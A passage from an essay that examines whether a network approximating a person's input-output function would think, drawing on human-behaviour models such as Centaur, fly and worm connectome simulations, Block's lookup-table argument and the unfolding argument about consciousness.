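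Their second limit is a better objection to the network trained on single rounds. If all its examples involved players with between $1 and $1,000, the theorem guarantees nothing about a player with $1 million. The network will still work if its design makes it learn the factor by which wealth changes, but it may fail if it has to learn the new amount directly. The same risk applies to a simulated brain, because nearly every state of a whole brain is new. The local design that kept the network small also helps here. A subnetwork that models one short stretch of nerve membrane needs examples only of what such stretches do, and an original idea may be a new combination of ordinary local events.

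The behaviour version has no comparable defence. Its rule connects remarks with replies, and next year's remarks may be about events that haven't happened yet and use words that don't exist yet. Recordings of past conversations may not be enough to predict the person's replies, even if a suitable network exists.

Landgrebe and Smith add that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one path of a non-ergodic system and wouldn't forecast an open environment. That's true, but neither version of the argument depends on such a forecast. P3 requires a path the person could have followed, and an exact simulation provides one.

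They also say that human brains respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, an ability they call intelligence. If so, at least one kind of finite physical system can handle such processes, and the remaining question is whether training can produce another.

### Benchmarks and new results

Most of Landgrebe and Smith's complaints about AI benchmarks are well founded. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model did not consistently solve, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. On a newer benchmark with unpublished code, leading models initially scored about 23%, compared with over 70% on the old one, though Landgrebe and Smith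 acknowledge that the new problems were also harder.

They think bad tests weaken the case that machines have general intelligence but don't show that machines lack it. However, they also predict that machines will fail whenever they are given a sequence of tokens (the words and pieces of words that language models process) that wasn't in their training data.

That prediction has fared badly. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem in the theory of computation that had been open since the late 1970s, as Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The models couldn't have memorised a proof, because none existed. Both proofs also come in versions that a computer can check, so their success didn't depend on human raters' taste.

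Landgrebe and Smith could answer that mathematics is a "logic system", their term for a system that explicit rules can capture, and that their thesis is about open-ended situations such as conversation. But AI systems have improved at conversation too. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

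These results are evidence that machines can handle more than what they have seen before, but not that a network can copy a person, because a machine that out-argues debating champions isn't matching anyone's behaviour.

### "Not yet known" and "impossible"

Rapaport criticised the first edition of Landgrebe and Smith's book for conflating the claim that no currently known mathematics can fully model complex systems with the claim that no mathematics ever could. Landgrebe and Smith assert the second, Rapaport argues, but support only the first. They offer no impossibility proof comparable to Turing's for the halting problem. They cite eminent physicists who thought the necessary revolution in mathematics would never come, but that doesn't show it is impossible, since our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus either.

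In their book, Landgrebe and Smith compare general machine intelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Rapaport replies that well-established physical laws rule out perpetual motion, whereas Landgrebe and Smith have shown at most that modelling a brain is extremely difficult. In the 2026 paper, they still say they "do not think" the human mind can create the necessary mathematics, with or without the help of trained networks. This forecast about what people will achieve may be correct, but it hasn't been proved.

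Rapaport's other main criticism is that a machine can be as intelligent as a person without modelling anything perfectly, since people make mistakes in emergencies, miss puns and crash cars. Human intelligence also varies, and a machine only has to fall somewhere within the human range. No generic brain exists to copy, and Rapaport sees no need to copy any particular person's.

This is a good defence of artificial intelligence, but it leaves out part of the function-approximation argument. Under B2 and P2, a network can come as close as one likes to a given person, and B3 and P4 rely on that closeness to conclude that the network thinks. If the network only has to be roughly as capable as people, a defender needs another reason to believe that it thinks.

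### Networks trained on human data

Engineers already train networks on human behaviour, though on much narrower targets than a whole person.

A language model's first and longest stage of training uses text by many writers. The model takes a stretch of text and outputs a probability for each possible next token. The loss for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token the writer used. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies. If 30% of writers continue "My favourite colour is" with "blue" and 20% with "green", the ideal model gives those words probabilities of 30% and 20%. Someone whose favourite colour is green doesn't choose words with those odds, and perhaps no individual writer does.

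The ideal prediction is much closer to what a particular author would write next after a thousand pages by that author than after a short passage. So the function that language models approximate reflects how individual writers write, but only as far as their earlier text identifies them. Companies then train the models further to give answers that human raters prefer or that pass automatic checks, which moves the models away from imitating writers.

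Centaur is a language model adapted to predict what people do in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, collected the results of 160 experiments, with 60,092 participants and more than 10 million choices, and wrote them out as text. They started from Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 70 billion weights. They kept those weights fixed and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the original total. Training the new weights took about five days on a single chip. The loss included only the participants' responses, so the network learned to predict choices and not the wording of the instructions.

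Binz and colleagues scored the models by the average of −ln p, where p is now the probability the model gave to the participant's choice, so lower scores are better. The percentages in the table are these scores converted back into typical values of p.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the new weights | Specialised psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 (64%) | 0.58 (56%) | 0.56 (57%) |
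| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 (60%) | 0.63 (53%) | 0.61 (54%) |
| A choice among three options, a number absent from similar tasks in training | 0.42 (66%) | 0.62 (54%) | 0.98 (38%) |
| Logical reasoning, a subject absent from training | 1.65 (19%) | 1.92 (15%) | none available |

Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with specialised models, and Centaur beat them in all but one of the experiments. They also had Centaur respond to its own earlier choices instead of a participant's. In a game with two options whose rewards were unknown, it earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored the options in similar ways.

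In the three-option task, a random guesser would score about 1.10, so Centaur is far better than chance at predicting human choices in a task it had not seen. Van Rooij and colleagues infer from their theorem that AI systems don't capture human behaviour even approximately, and this result is some evidence against that. They could reply that laboratory tasks are too simple to count, since their theorem concerns what happens as situations become more complex. They also warn that anyone who finds an AI system very human-like isn't testing it critically enough.

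Some critics have tested Centaur in a similar way. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that it could recall 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, where people usually manage about seven. So a model that matches people well on the experiments used to test it may not behave like them, or share their limits, on other tasks.

Centaur's function takes the description of an experiment and a participant's choices so far, and returns the probability of each possible next choice. Its data average only about 178 choices per participant. Like a language model, it learns about a population and can adapt to one person only through that person's recent behavior.

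*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), from a project led by Joon Sung Park at Stanford, comes closer to modelling individuals. The researchers collected two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. They gave an existing language model the transcript of one person's interview, rather than training a new network for each person, and asked it to answer survey questions as that person would. Its answers to a large social survey matched the participants' own about 69% of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their earlier answers about 81% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the project's headline result of 85%.

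That ratio adjusts for people's inconsistency, but a high score doesn't mean that the model captures the person well. Many survey answers can be predicted from someone's general outlook, which a two-hour interview is likely to reveal. The model was less accurate at predicting how people behaved in economic games. The function now belongs to one particular person, but its inputs are survey questions and its outputs are choices from a short list of answers.

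## How far have simulations of real nervous systems got?

When a language model answers a survey as a particular person would, it copies a few of that person's choices but nothing of their brain. Other researchers map an animal's nervous system, run the map as a network and see what behaviour it produces. Nobody has done this for a whole person, but several groups have tried it with worms and flies. Those attempts are the nearest anyone has come to testing the physical version of the argument.

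### The worm

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had its connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, for decades (The Transmitter, *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*). In 2011 David Dalrymple, who worked on a worm simulation at MIT, wrote that it would be extremely surprising if simulating the worm were still an open problem in 2020. Dalrymple later abandoned the project, and Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* (2025) still calls the problem open.

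Researchers have partly simulated the worm *C. elegans*. A 2024 model from Beijing includes 136 of the worm's 302 neurons, moves only forward in a zigzag and doesn't learn, according to *The biggest mystery in neuroscience, according to me* (2025). The open-source project OpenWorm now simulates crawling with all 302 neurons and 95 muscles, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. A real worm also finds food, mates, lays eggs and avoids predators.

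The map predicts the neurons' activity poorly. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used light to activate neurons in worms and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals did not spread as models based on the anatomy predicted, partly because neurons also influence each other through routes outside their synapses that the map doesn't show. In the terms of the argument, a connectome describes part of the worm's state but doesn't give the transition function.

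### One rule for every neuron

A fruit fly's brain has more than 400 times as many neurons as the worm. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated it with almost no fitting:

1. They took a connectome of 127,400 neurons, which gives the number of synapses from each neuron to every other.
2. Software had predicted from microscope images which chemical each neuron releases. They used this to decide whether a neuron excites or inhibits the neurons it connects to.
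3. They gave every neuron the same rule. Its voltage rests at −52 millivolts, moves up or down with its inputs, and leaks back towards −52 when they stop. If the voltage reaches −45, the neuron fires, returns to −52 and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds. The spike affects other neurons 1.8 milliseconds later.
4. They set the strength of each connection to its number of synapses times a single constant, the same for the whole brain. This was the only number they fitted. They chose 0.275 millivolts because it made a feeding neuron respond to sugar at about 80% of its maximum rate.

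With voltages in millivolts and time in milliseconds, the rule in step 3 is

dv/dt = (g − (v + 52))/20  and  dg/dt = −g/5

where v is the neuron's voltage and g is the push it gets from other neurons. An arriving spike changes g by 0.275 for each synapse, upwards if the sender is excitatory and downwards if it is inhibitory. Because the push fades faster than the voltage can follow, the voltage rises by only about 16% of the push. One spike therefore has to arrive through about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire.

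This is a recurrent network, but its weights come from synapse counts, not training. MN9, the feeding neuron in step 4, lifts part of the fly's proboscis, the tube it eats with. Strong sugar input made MN9 fire in every simulation. When Shiu and colleagues randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 simulations.

The model also predicted that 11 of 106 types of neuron would make the fly extend its proboscis, and that the rest would not. When the researchers switched on each type with light in living flies, 10 of the 11 caused extension, as did 4 of the other 95. So 101 of the 106 predictions were correct, though predicting no response every time would have got 92 right. More impressively, the model predicted that a group of taste neurons, which researchers had thought attracted flies, would suppress feeding, and experiments confirmed it. Overall, 91% of 164 testable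 predictions agreed with experiments, or 84% without the test of the 106 types.

Some failures have a clear cause. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, but the model predicted no effect. Phantom inhibits a second type of neuron, which inhibits a third type that helps drive MN9. Shiu and colleagues suspect that in a living fly, Phantom silences the second type, which lets the third fire. In the model, every neuron is silent until something excites it, so Phantom has nothing to silence.

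### Giving the fly a body

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems, where Shiu now works, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain. Its video shows a simulated fly walking towards food, stopping to clean dust off itself, and eating. The company plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the demonstration more modestly, as a combination of published parts. Shiu's brain model and a simulated body run in alternating 15-millisecond steps. Virtual sugar or dust activates the matching sensory neurons, and activity spreads through the brain model. A program then reads a few of the descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body and number over 1,000 in a real fly. Two types control steering,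 for instance, and another controls forward speed.

The staff chose by hand how strongly each of these neurons affects the body. The leg movements come from separate controllers already trained to imitate real flies. Eon Systems compares this to driving a car, where you can predict a good deal from the positions of the steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. But in this comparison the simulated brain works only the steering wheel and pedals, and the engine includes the coordination of the six legs, which the separate controllers handle.

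The simulated fly's vision had little effect on its behaviour, and the company calls it somewhat "decorative". Learning, hunger and hormonal changes are also largely missing, so a meal doesn't make the fly less hungry. P1 leaves out a person's history because the past leaves traces in the present state, but the simulated fly's past leaves almost no traces in its state.

### The digital sphinx

Two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington replied with *The digital sphinx* (2026), which joined the connectome of the 302-neuron worm to a simulated fly body.

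An ordinary artificial network translated signals from the fly's body into input for the worm's neurons, and the activity of the worm's motor neurons into signals for the fly's legs. The team kept the worm part fixed and trained the translating network by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and adjusts its weights to earn a higher score. The more closely the leg movements matched those of real flies, the higher the score. After training, the sphinx walked realistically.

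A worm has no legs, so its connectome can't contain a fly's way of coordinating them, and the coordination must have come from the trained network. The universal approximation theorem helps explain how: if the worm connectome's activity carries enough information about what the body is doing, a flexible enough network can turn it into whatever leg movements earn a high score. A fly connectome in the same place might contribute just as little, and we couldn't tell from the walking.

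The experiment therefore shows that we can't conclude a simulation's brain works like a fly's just because the simulation walks like a fly. This is a problem for anyone who builds the physical version and wants to know whether it has succeeded. Natural conversation from a simulated person would be weak evidence that the network was passing through that person's brain states, especially if engineers had trained any part of it on conversation.

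However, the sphinx reproduced only walking, a rhythmic behaviour. One of the three reviewers for the journal *eLife* suspected that a worm connectome would be harder to adapt to other behaviours, such as navigating by sight. The same reviewer doubted that the model was meaningless for walking, because a worm's neurons also produce rhythms, which the trained network might have used.

The reviewers asked for comparisons that could settle this, such as replacing the worm's connectome with a random network, a shuffled one or a simpler system. They also asked the team to say which biological measurements were missing and why those mattered. One reviewer asked how the team could have discovered that the model was bad if, for example, they had unknowingly put a fly's brain in the middle. The version on *eLife*'s site is the original preprint, without the new comparisons.

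The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga, who thinks any random network might produce a walking fly if it were connected to the body the way Eon's was. Shiu partly agreed, saying Eon's fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

### What a better map leaves out

Shiu's model covered only the brain, so Eon needed something else to move the legs. A fly's leg motor neurons are in its nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord. In September 2026, Berg, Beckett and colleagues published a single map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with the neck connecting them intact, in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. The map contains 166,700 neurons and about 125 million synapses. The reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to the MRC Laboratory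 of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026).

Anyone can download the map, and within days people were posting videos of the fly's brain playing the video games Doom and Beat Saber. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) reports that most of the demonstrations whose source Mineault could find did not run a full loop from the senses through the connectome to movement. The maker of the Beat Saber fly said it had learned only one track and couldn't play others, so it was hardly using what it saw. Other projects trained a flexible network on top of the connectome, as in the sphinx, or trained the connectome's own weights.

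Mineault also explains that even an excellent connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not how much current each synapse passes, how long the signal takes, or the neurons' electrical properties, such as how much input makes them fire. Shiu's model fills these gaps with the same guesses throughout the brain. That it works at all suggests that the wiring determines a good deal of what a fly does, but flies have unusually uniform brains. Mineault notes that in a mammal's cortex, more of the function comes from learning.

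### Does the wiring do the work?

Two studies from late 2026 ran the kind of comparison that the sphinx's reviewers had requested. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer et al., 2026) used a map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord, with Shiu's settings and no training. The simulated fly searched for 32 odour sources in nine walled arenas. It reached 95% of them with the real wiring, but only 18% after random rewiring that kept each neuron's number of connections. This looks like strong evidence that the fly finds food because of its particular wiring.

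In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) rebuilt the experiment to see where the result came from. Minnick's team had written a rule, placed between the network and the legs, that compares the odour on the fly's left and right and turns the fly accordingly. The network gives the rule a single number, the valence, which sets how strongly the fly turns towards or away from the odour. The valence comes from the output of a part of the brain called the mushroom body. The table shows how many of the 32 sources the fly reached on average.

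| Network | Minnick and colleagues | Muñoz Arias's rebuild | Rebuild with the valence fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real wiring | 30.3 | 22.8 | 23.5 |
| Shuffled wiring | 5.8 | 6.2 | 22.9 |
| Mushroom body disabled | 3.5 | 2.7 | 24.8 |

With the real wiring, the rebuild scored lower than the original, but the pattern was the same. Once Muñoz Arias fixed the valence, the shuffled network did as well as the real one. When the turning rule was switched off, the real network reached only 1.9 sources, no better than random wandering. So the real wiring mattered in the original experiment because it produced a large positive number, which shuffling usually destroyed. Minnick and colleagues had found something similar in a smaller arena, and they say their results don't show that the connectome computes the turn.

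They also added learning, which Eon's fly lacked. While the fly walked in the odour, a simulated punishment signal weakened certain synapses in its mushroom body. All 20 flies reached the source before training, and none did afterwards. But in the unaltered network, punishment without the odour had the same effect, so the flies hadn't learned to connect the two. They learned the connection only after the team cut the strength of one class of synapses to 15%. The researchers supplied both the learning rule and the punishment, so the experiment shows that the wiring can support learning when these are added.

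Muñoz Arias ran the male and female fly connectomes in simulated bodies to see what they do without help. Sugar made the fly extend its proboscis every time. The legs resisted when pushed, and this reflex persisted in 39 of 40 trials of different artificial muscles and motors. But the fly could not hold itself up or walk on six legs, and in free flight it tipped over within a quarter of a second. It walked and flew only with engineered controllers, which the connectome could steer.

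There are several possible reasons. The number of synapses is only a rough guide to a connection's strength, the models leave out most electrical connections and the chemicals that adjust whole circuits, and the simulated body may move differently from a real one. Some of the missing details may not matter. The feeding response survived when Muñoz Arias swapped connections among neurons of the same type, though it almost disappeared when synapse counts were shuffled. This is mildly encouraging for the physical version, which requires some level of detail coarser than every connection to be good enough. But feeding is a reflex that flies share, and swapping connections in this way may destroy the details that make one person different from another.

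### Mice and people

The male fly's connectome is the largest map of a whole brain so far by number of neurons. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, and simulations of it cover parts of it, such as a 50,000-neuron column in the visual cortex or the ten-million-neuron cortex simulated on Fugaku.

The Fudan simulation of a whole human brain is, in a loose sense, the closest anyone has come to simulating a particular person, because the researchers based its wiring on an MRI scan of one of their own brains. But such a scan is far too coarse to show which neurons connect. The researchers also gave each simulated neuron an average of only 600 synapses, which Asimov Press puts at a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

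A better simulation of a mammal needs a better map of the connections between its neurons, called a connectome. The estimated cost of a mouse connectome fell at least 70-fold between 2023 and early 2026. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that making one would take up to 17 years. Imaging would cost $200–300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Having people check the computer's tracing of the neurons would cost another $7–21 billion, at least 95% of the total. In early 2026 Asimov Press estimated that the whole job would take about five years and cost about $100 million.

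Three new methods account for the difference. One swells the tissue to 20 times its size so that cheaper light microscopes can replace electron microscopes. Another gives neurons distinct colours to make them easier to tell apart, and the third uses AI for much of the checking. The lower figure is a forecast, since nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain this way. But if the forecast is right, the map that Eon's mouse would need will be ready about three years after the mouse is due.

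A finished mouse map would still lack the strengths and delays missing from the fly maps. One way to fill the gap is to record an animal's brain activity and then map the same brain. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes a preliminary dataset of this kind for a young zebrafish, which is small and transparent enough for researchers to observe activity throughout its brain.

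They consider a model of the human brain out of reach for now. At the rate of the male fly project, mapping a mouse brain would take about 18,000 years of human labour, and a human brain about 23 million.

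## Would a network with the same outputs as a person be thinking?

The simulated fly that walked on a worm's connectome had realistic outputs but the wrong brain. According to B3, the last premise of the behaviour version, anything that responds to everything as a thinking person would is itself thinking, so the wrong brain wouldn't matter if the outputs matched completely. Critics usually attack B3 by describing a device that meets this condition but plainly doesn't think. The philosopher Ned Block described the best-known example in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981).

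### Block's machine

Imagine a machine that stores every possible hour-long typed conversation in which the second speaker talks sensibly, as an ordinary person would. When an interrogator types a remark, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one and types its second line. After the interrogator's next remark, it finds the conversations that begin with all three lines so far and types the fourth line of one of them. It continues this way until the hour is up.

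A tidier version stores a tree with a branch for everything the interrogator might type at each point and a single prepared reply to each. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that the tree must also store the timing of each reply. People usually add 347 and 702 faster than they divide 40,803 by 203, so a machine that took equally long over both would reveal that it wasn't a person.

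The machine's reply depends on the whole conversation so far, which is how B1 treats a person's history. It can therefore use the interrogator's name, revise an earlier answer or refer back to a joke. If the programmers base the replies on a particular aunt, the machine will talk like her for an hour. Block still concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers.

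Block calls the view behind this verdict psychologism. It holds that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal information processing that produces it, so two systems could have the same actual and potential behaviour and still differ in intelligence. Under psychologism, some ways of producing the right answers don't count as intelligent, but an intelligent system doesn't have to work like a human brain.

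The example is especially awkward for the function-approximation argument because the step-and-bump network was practically a lookup table. A defender who relies on B2 alone can't rule out that the "large enough" network is Block's machine built from artificial neurons.

### Two ways to multiply

The disagreement is easier to see in a much smaller case. julianrdcosta's *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious* compares two chips that multiply single digits. One stores all 100 answers, including 56 for 7 times 8. The other shifts and adds binary numbers. Because 7 is 111 in binary, or 4 + 2 + 1, this chip shifts the digits of 8 one place to get 16 and another place to get 32, then adds 8, 16 and 32 to get 56.

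The two chips give the same answers, but they fail and scale differently. If one cell fails, the storing chip gets one multiplication wrong, whereas a fault in the other chip's adder makes many answers wrong. To multiply ten-digit numbers, the storing chip would need 10²⁰ cells, while the adding chip would need only longer registers and more steps.

Even if the adding chip works out the answer and the storing chip doesn't, that alone doesn't prove Block right. A child who knows the times table also says "56" without working anything out, and nobody thinks this shows a lack of intelligence. But the child can usually do something else when memory fails, while Block's machine has only its memory.

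### A table that wouldn't fit

With single digits, the storing chip needs about 3,000 transistors and the adding chip about 1,500, a small difference that hides how fast tables grow. julianrdcosta also works out the table for Pythia 12B, a small language model. It has a vocabulary of 50,688 tokens and reads up to 2,048 of them at once. The table needs an entry for every way of filling those positions:

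50,688^2,048 ≈ 10^9,636 entries.

The exponent comes from writing 50,688 as about 10^4.705 and multiplying 4.705 by 2,048. Each entry holds the probabilities of all 50,688 possible next tokens, so at eight bytes per probability, the table takes up 1.8 × 10^9,641 bytes. Pythia takes up about 40 billion bytes and fits on a laptop.

Even if every one of the universe's roughly 10⁷⁸ atoms could hold an entry, the table would cover inputs of only 16 tokens, or about a dozen words. Most sequences of tokens are gibberish, and we could leave those out if the interrogator agreed to write only sensible text. But with just ten sensible choices at each of the 2,048 positions, a full table would still have 10^2,048 entries.

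The computer scientist Stuart Shieber turned this kind of estimate into a proof about the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell a computer from a person. He calculated how much information any region of space and time can hold and transmit, assuming only the laws of physics. According to *…“blockhead” argument…*, a short post about the proof, a machine that had memorised its answers could pass only if the test lasted no more than a few seconds.

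This is a good answer to Block when applied to actual machines. An actual machine that keeps up a sensible conversation for an hour can't be looking up whole replies, so its behaviour is evidence of substantial internal processing, even if we don't know what kind.

A defender of the function-approximation argument can't simply borrow this answer. The defender answered the objection about the resources a network would need by allowing networks of any size, and so can't then exclude the table for being too big. B2 would have to be about networks that could physically exist, and the universal approximation theorem doesn't establish that version. Establishing it would require a further premise, for example that a person's responses break down into small functions with few inputs each. That is plausible, but nobody has proved it.

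### Who did the thinking?

McDermott argues that we can't be sure the table is unintelligent, and proposes three ground rules for discussing it. The table must be complete rather than a collection of conversational tricks. Conscious people may not create it by acting out every possible reply. And we must leave open the possibility that cognitive science will one day produce a computer model that accounts for everything about the human mind except, perhaps, felt experience.

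If such a model exists, an automatic procedure could convert it into a table without anyone choosing the replies. Compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, do this on a small scale when they replace 7 × 8 in a program with 56. The table would be an "optimised" version of the model, and McDermott argues that we should grant it whatever mental states we grant the original. It would be just as intelligent but have a shorter lifespan, because its conversations end after an hour. He thinks people overlook this because they compare a person with the trivial program that searches the table, rather than with the whole table.

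This undermines Block's remark that the intelligence belongs to the programmers, since no programmer wrote the replies. The thinking could instead have happened while the table was being made, because the obvious way to fill it in is to run the model through every possible conversation. If the model thinks when it runs, making the table involves a vast amount of thinking, and looking up an answer perhaps involves none. Similarly, somebody or something once multiplied 7 by 8 to fill the storing chip's cell, but the chip doesn't multiply them again when it reads the cell.

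In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees with Block that the machine isn't intelligent, but attributes this to how it uses language, not to its internal processes. Ben-Yami compares the machine to a suitor reciting love poetry that someone else is whispering. The comparison fits a table that people wrote better than it fits McDermott's, where no person supplies the words.

### Is a feasible cost part of thinking?

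The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson has suggested that the size of the table might matter in principle as well as in practice. Complexity theorists distinguish programs whose use of time or memory grows as a fixed power of the input's length from those whose use grows exponentially. For a 100-digit input, n² steps come to 10,000, which a computer can do almost instantly, while 2ⁿ steps come to about 10³⁰, which would take 40 billion years at a trillion steps a second. In a 2011 essay on why philosophers should care about computational complexity, Aaronson considers the view that this difference in growth is why a program of feasible size could be intelligent while an exponentially large table with the same answers would not be. He finds the view interesting but doesn't commit to it.

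Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, rejects a similar view held by the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who thought the task of intelligence was to avoid exponentially long searches. Pelczar replies that an inefficient way of thinking is still a way of thinking. Warm-blooded animals use much more energy than cold-blooded ones to keep their bodies at a workable temperature, but they still do it. We can also imagine beings whose brains do everything ours do with less energy. Their greater efficiency wouldn't make us mindless, so Pelczar asks why ours should make the table mindless.

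That is a strong reply to anyone who thinks minds have to be efficient, but it is weaker if efficiency is a symptom of something else. The adding chip uses little energy because it follows the same few steps for every pair of numbers, while the table uses a lot because none of its entries helps with any other. If understanding is partly a matter of handling many cases with the same method, the table lacks it no matter how much energy is available.

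### The case for outputs alone

Functionalism is the view that whether a system has a mind depends on how its states are organised and what they do, not on what it is made of. Most functionalists think the states deep inside the brain matter, so they agree with Block about the table. Pelczar defends a more liberal functionalism, in which only the brain's inputs and outputs matter. The outputs are the signals at the brain's edge, not the body's movements, so a completely paralysed person can still have a normal mind.

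Pelczar's version of Block's machine controls a whole body. A computer receives signals from the sense organs and looks them up in the first column of a spreadsheet. It sends the muscles the signals listed in the second column, then opens the spreadsheet whose number appears in the third. The third column allows the machine to learn, because without it the same input would always produce the same output. With the right entries, the body would behave in every situation as it would have with its original brain. Pelczar holds that this machine has beliefs, desires and intelligence, and offers two arguments.

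The causal argument starts from the ordinary idea that beliefs and desires directly cause what people do. The way the brain's outputs depend on its inputs directly controls a person's body, so Pelczar identifies having beliefs and desires with facts about that dependence. The evolutionary argument is that natural selection favoured brains both for the behaviour they produced and for their intelligence, from which Pelczar infers that intelligence is a matter of inputs and outputs.

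Block could resist both. The dependence of outputs on inputs summarises what a brain does, but the neurons in between bring it about. Saying that the adding chip produced 56 because it always does when given 7 and 8 is true but explains very little. The shifts and additions are a better candidate for the cause. Evolution might favour animals that can cross a river, but swimming and wading would still be different ways of crossing it.

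Pelczar expects this kind of resistance and challenges critics to say which internal features thinking requires. The philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson have proposed that earlier thoughts must help to produce later ones. This happens in a person, but the spreadsheets all exist in advance, and only the choice of sheet changes. Pelczar answers that the choice does depend on what happened earlier. Pelczar also imagines a demon who wrote down every state your brain could be in before you were born, and who now follows these notes to move your brain from each state to the next. Pelczar argues that you would still have your beliefs and desires.

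The demon example shows that prior writing does not by itself rule out thinking. But in that example a complete brain, with all its internal states, exists at every moment. The spreadsheet machine has nothing corresponding to those states except the number of the open sheet, and Block and Pelczar disagree about whether that is enough.

Pelczar makes a weaker claim about consciousness. Heَ argues that a law of nature may link experience to a brain's inputs and outputs, but that experience is not the same thing as those inputs and outputs. Neuroscientists separately dispute whether such a link exists, and the universal approximation theorem is one of the premises in that dispute.

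### Unfolding a loop

Several theories tie consciousness to the way a brain's parts act on one another. According to recurrent processing theory, the first sweep of signals through the brain's visual areas is unconscious, and experience begins when later areas send signals back to earlier ones. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) notes that, if this theory is right, purely feedforward networks will stay unconscious however intelligent they become. Integrated information theory uses a number called φ (phi) to measure how far a system's parts work as a whole, and φ is zero for every feedforward network.

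However, a feedforward network can do whatever a recurrent one does. For example, a recurrent unit might halve the number it holds at each step and add the new input. Given 4, 2 and 1 in turn, it would hold 4, then 4, then 3. A feedforward network can receive all three inputs at once and compute 4/4 + 2/2 + 1, which is also 3.

Engineers unroll larger networks by making a copy for each time step and connecting each copy to the next. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (2020) explains that unrolling a network with n memory units for t steps requires (t − 1) × n new units, which is far smaller than a lookup table. A brain of simple neurons updated once a millisecond would need only 300 copies to cover 300 milliseconds. *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* suggests instead that unrolling a human brain over even a few hundred milliseconds might take "supra-astronomical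 resources". That may be right if the network can have only one hidden layer.

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, use this equivalence against theories that identify consciousness with recurrence or φ. They argue from four premises:

1. The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements, and these rest on people's reports of their experiences.
2. For any recurrent system, some feedforward system has the same inputs and outputs, and vice versa.
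3. No experiment can distinguish two such systems unless it measures their internal workings.
4. We can't assume from the outset that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because the relation between the two is what we are trying to discover.

Suppose surgeons replaced the part of your brain that processes sound with a feedforward implant that sent the same signals to the rest of the brain. You would still say that you heard the rain and enjoyed it. Supporters of recurrent processing theory would have to either deny that you heard it or give up the theory, and no experiment could support their denial because you would pass every hearing test. Doerig and colleagues conclude that such theories are either false or outside science.

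We can also raise a feedforward network's φ as high as we like without changing its outputs, by inserting a highly integrated device and following it with layers that exactly undo its effect. Integrated information theory also derives what a system experiences from its structure, so with the right device, we could build a network that reported seeing a cat while, according to the theory, it was smelling ham.

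This shows that outputs can't settle whether the feedforward system is conscious, which is a problem for both critics and supporters of B3. Doerig and colleagues favour functionalist theories such as global workspace theory, which holds that consciousness is the making of information available throughout the brain. A feedforward network can do that too, by copying the information from layer to layer, where other parts can read it. But Block's machine would give the same reports without making information available to other parts, so someone could use its lookup table against global workspace theory as Doerig and colleagues use an unrolled network against recurrence.

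### Replies from the theories under attack

*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* states that an unconscious feedforward system could perform any behaviour of a conscious one. The theory starts from what its supporters take to be self-evident features of their own experience, so they don't think behaviour has to settle whether a system is conscious. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, answer that consciousness would then have no influence on what people report. They argue that we couldn't trust anyone's reports of their own experience, including those that support the theory's starting points.

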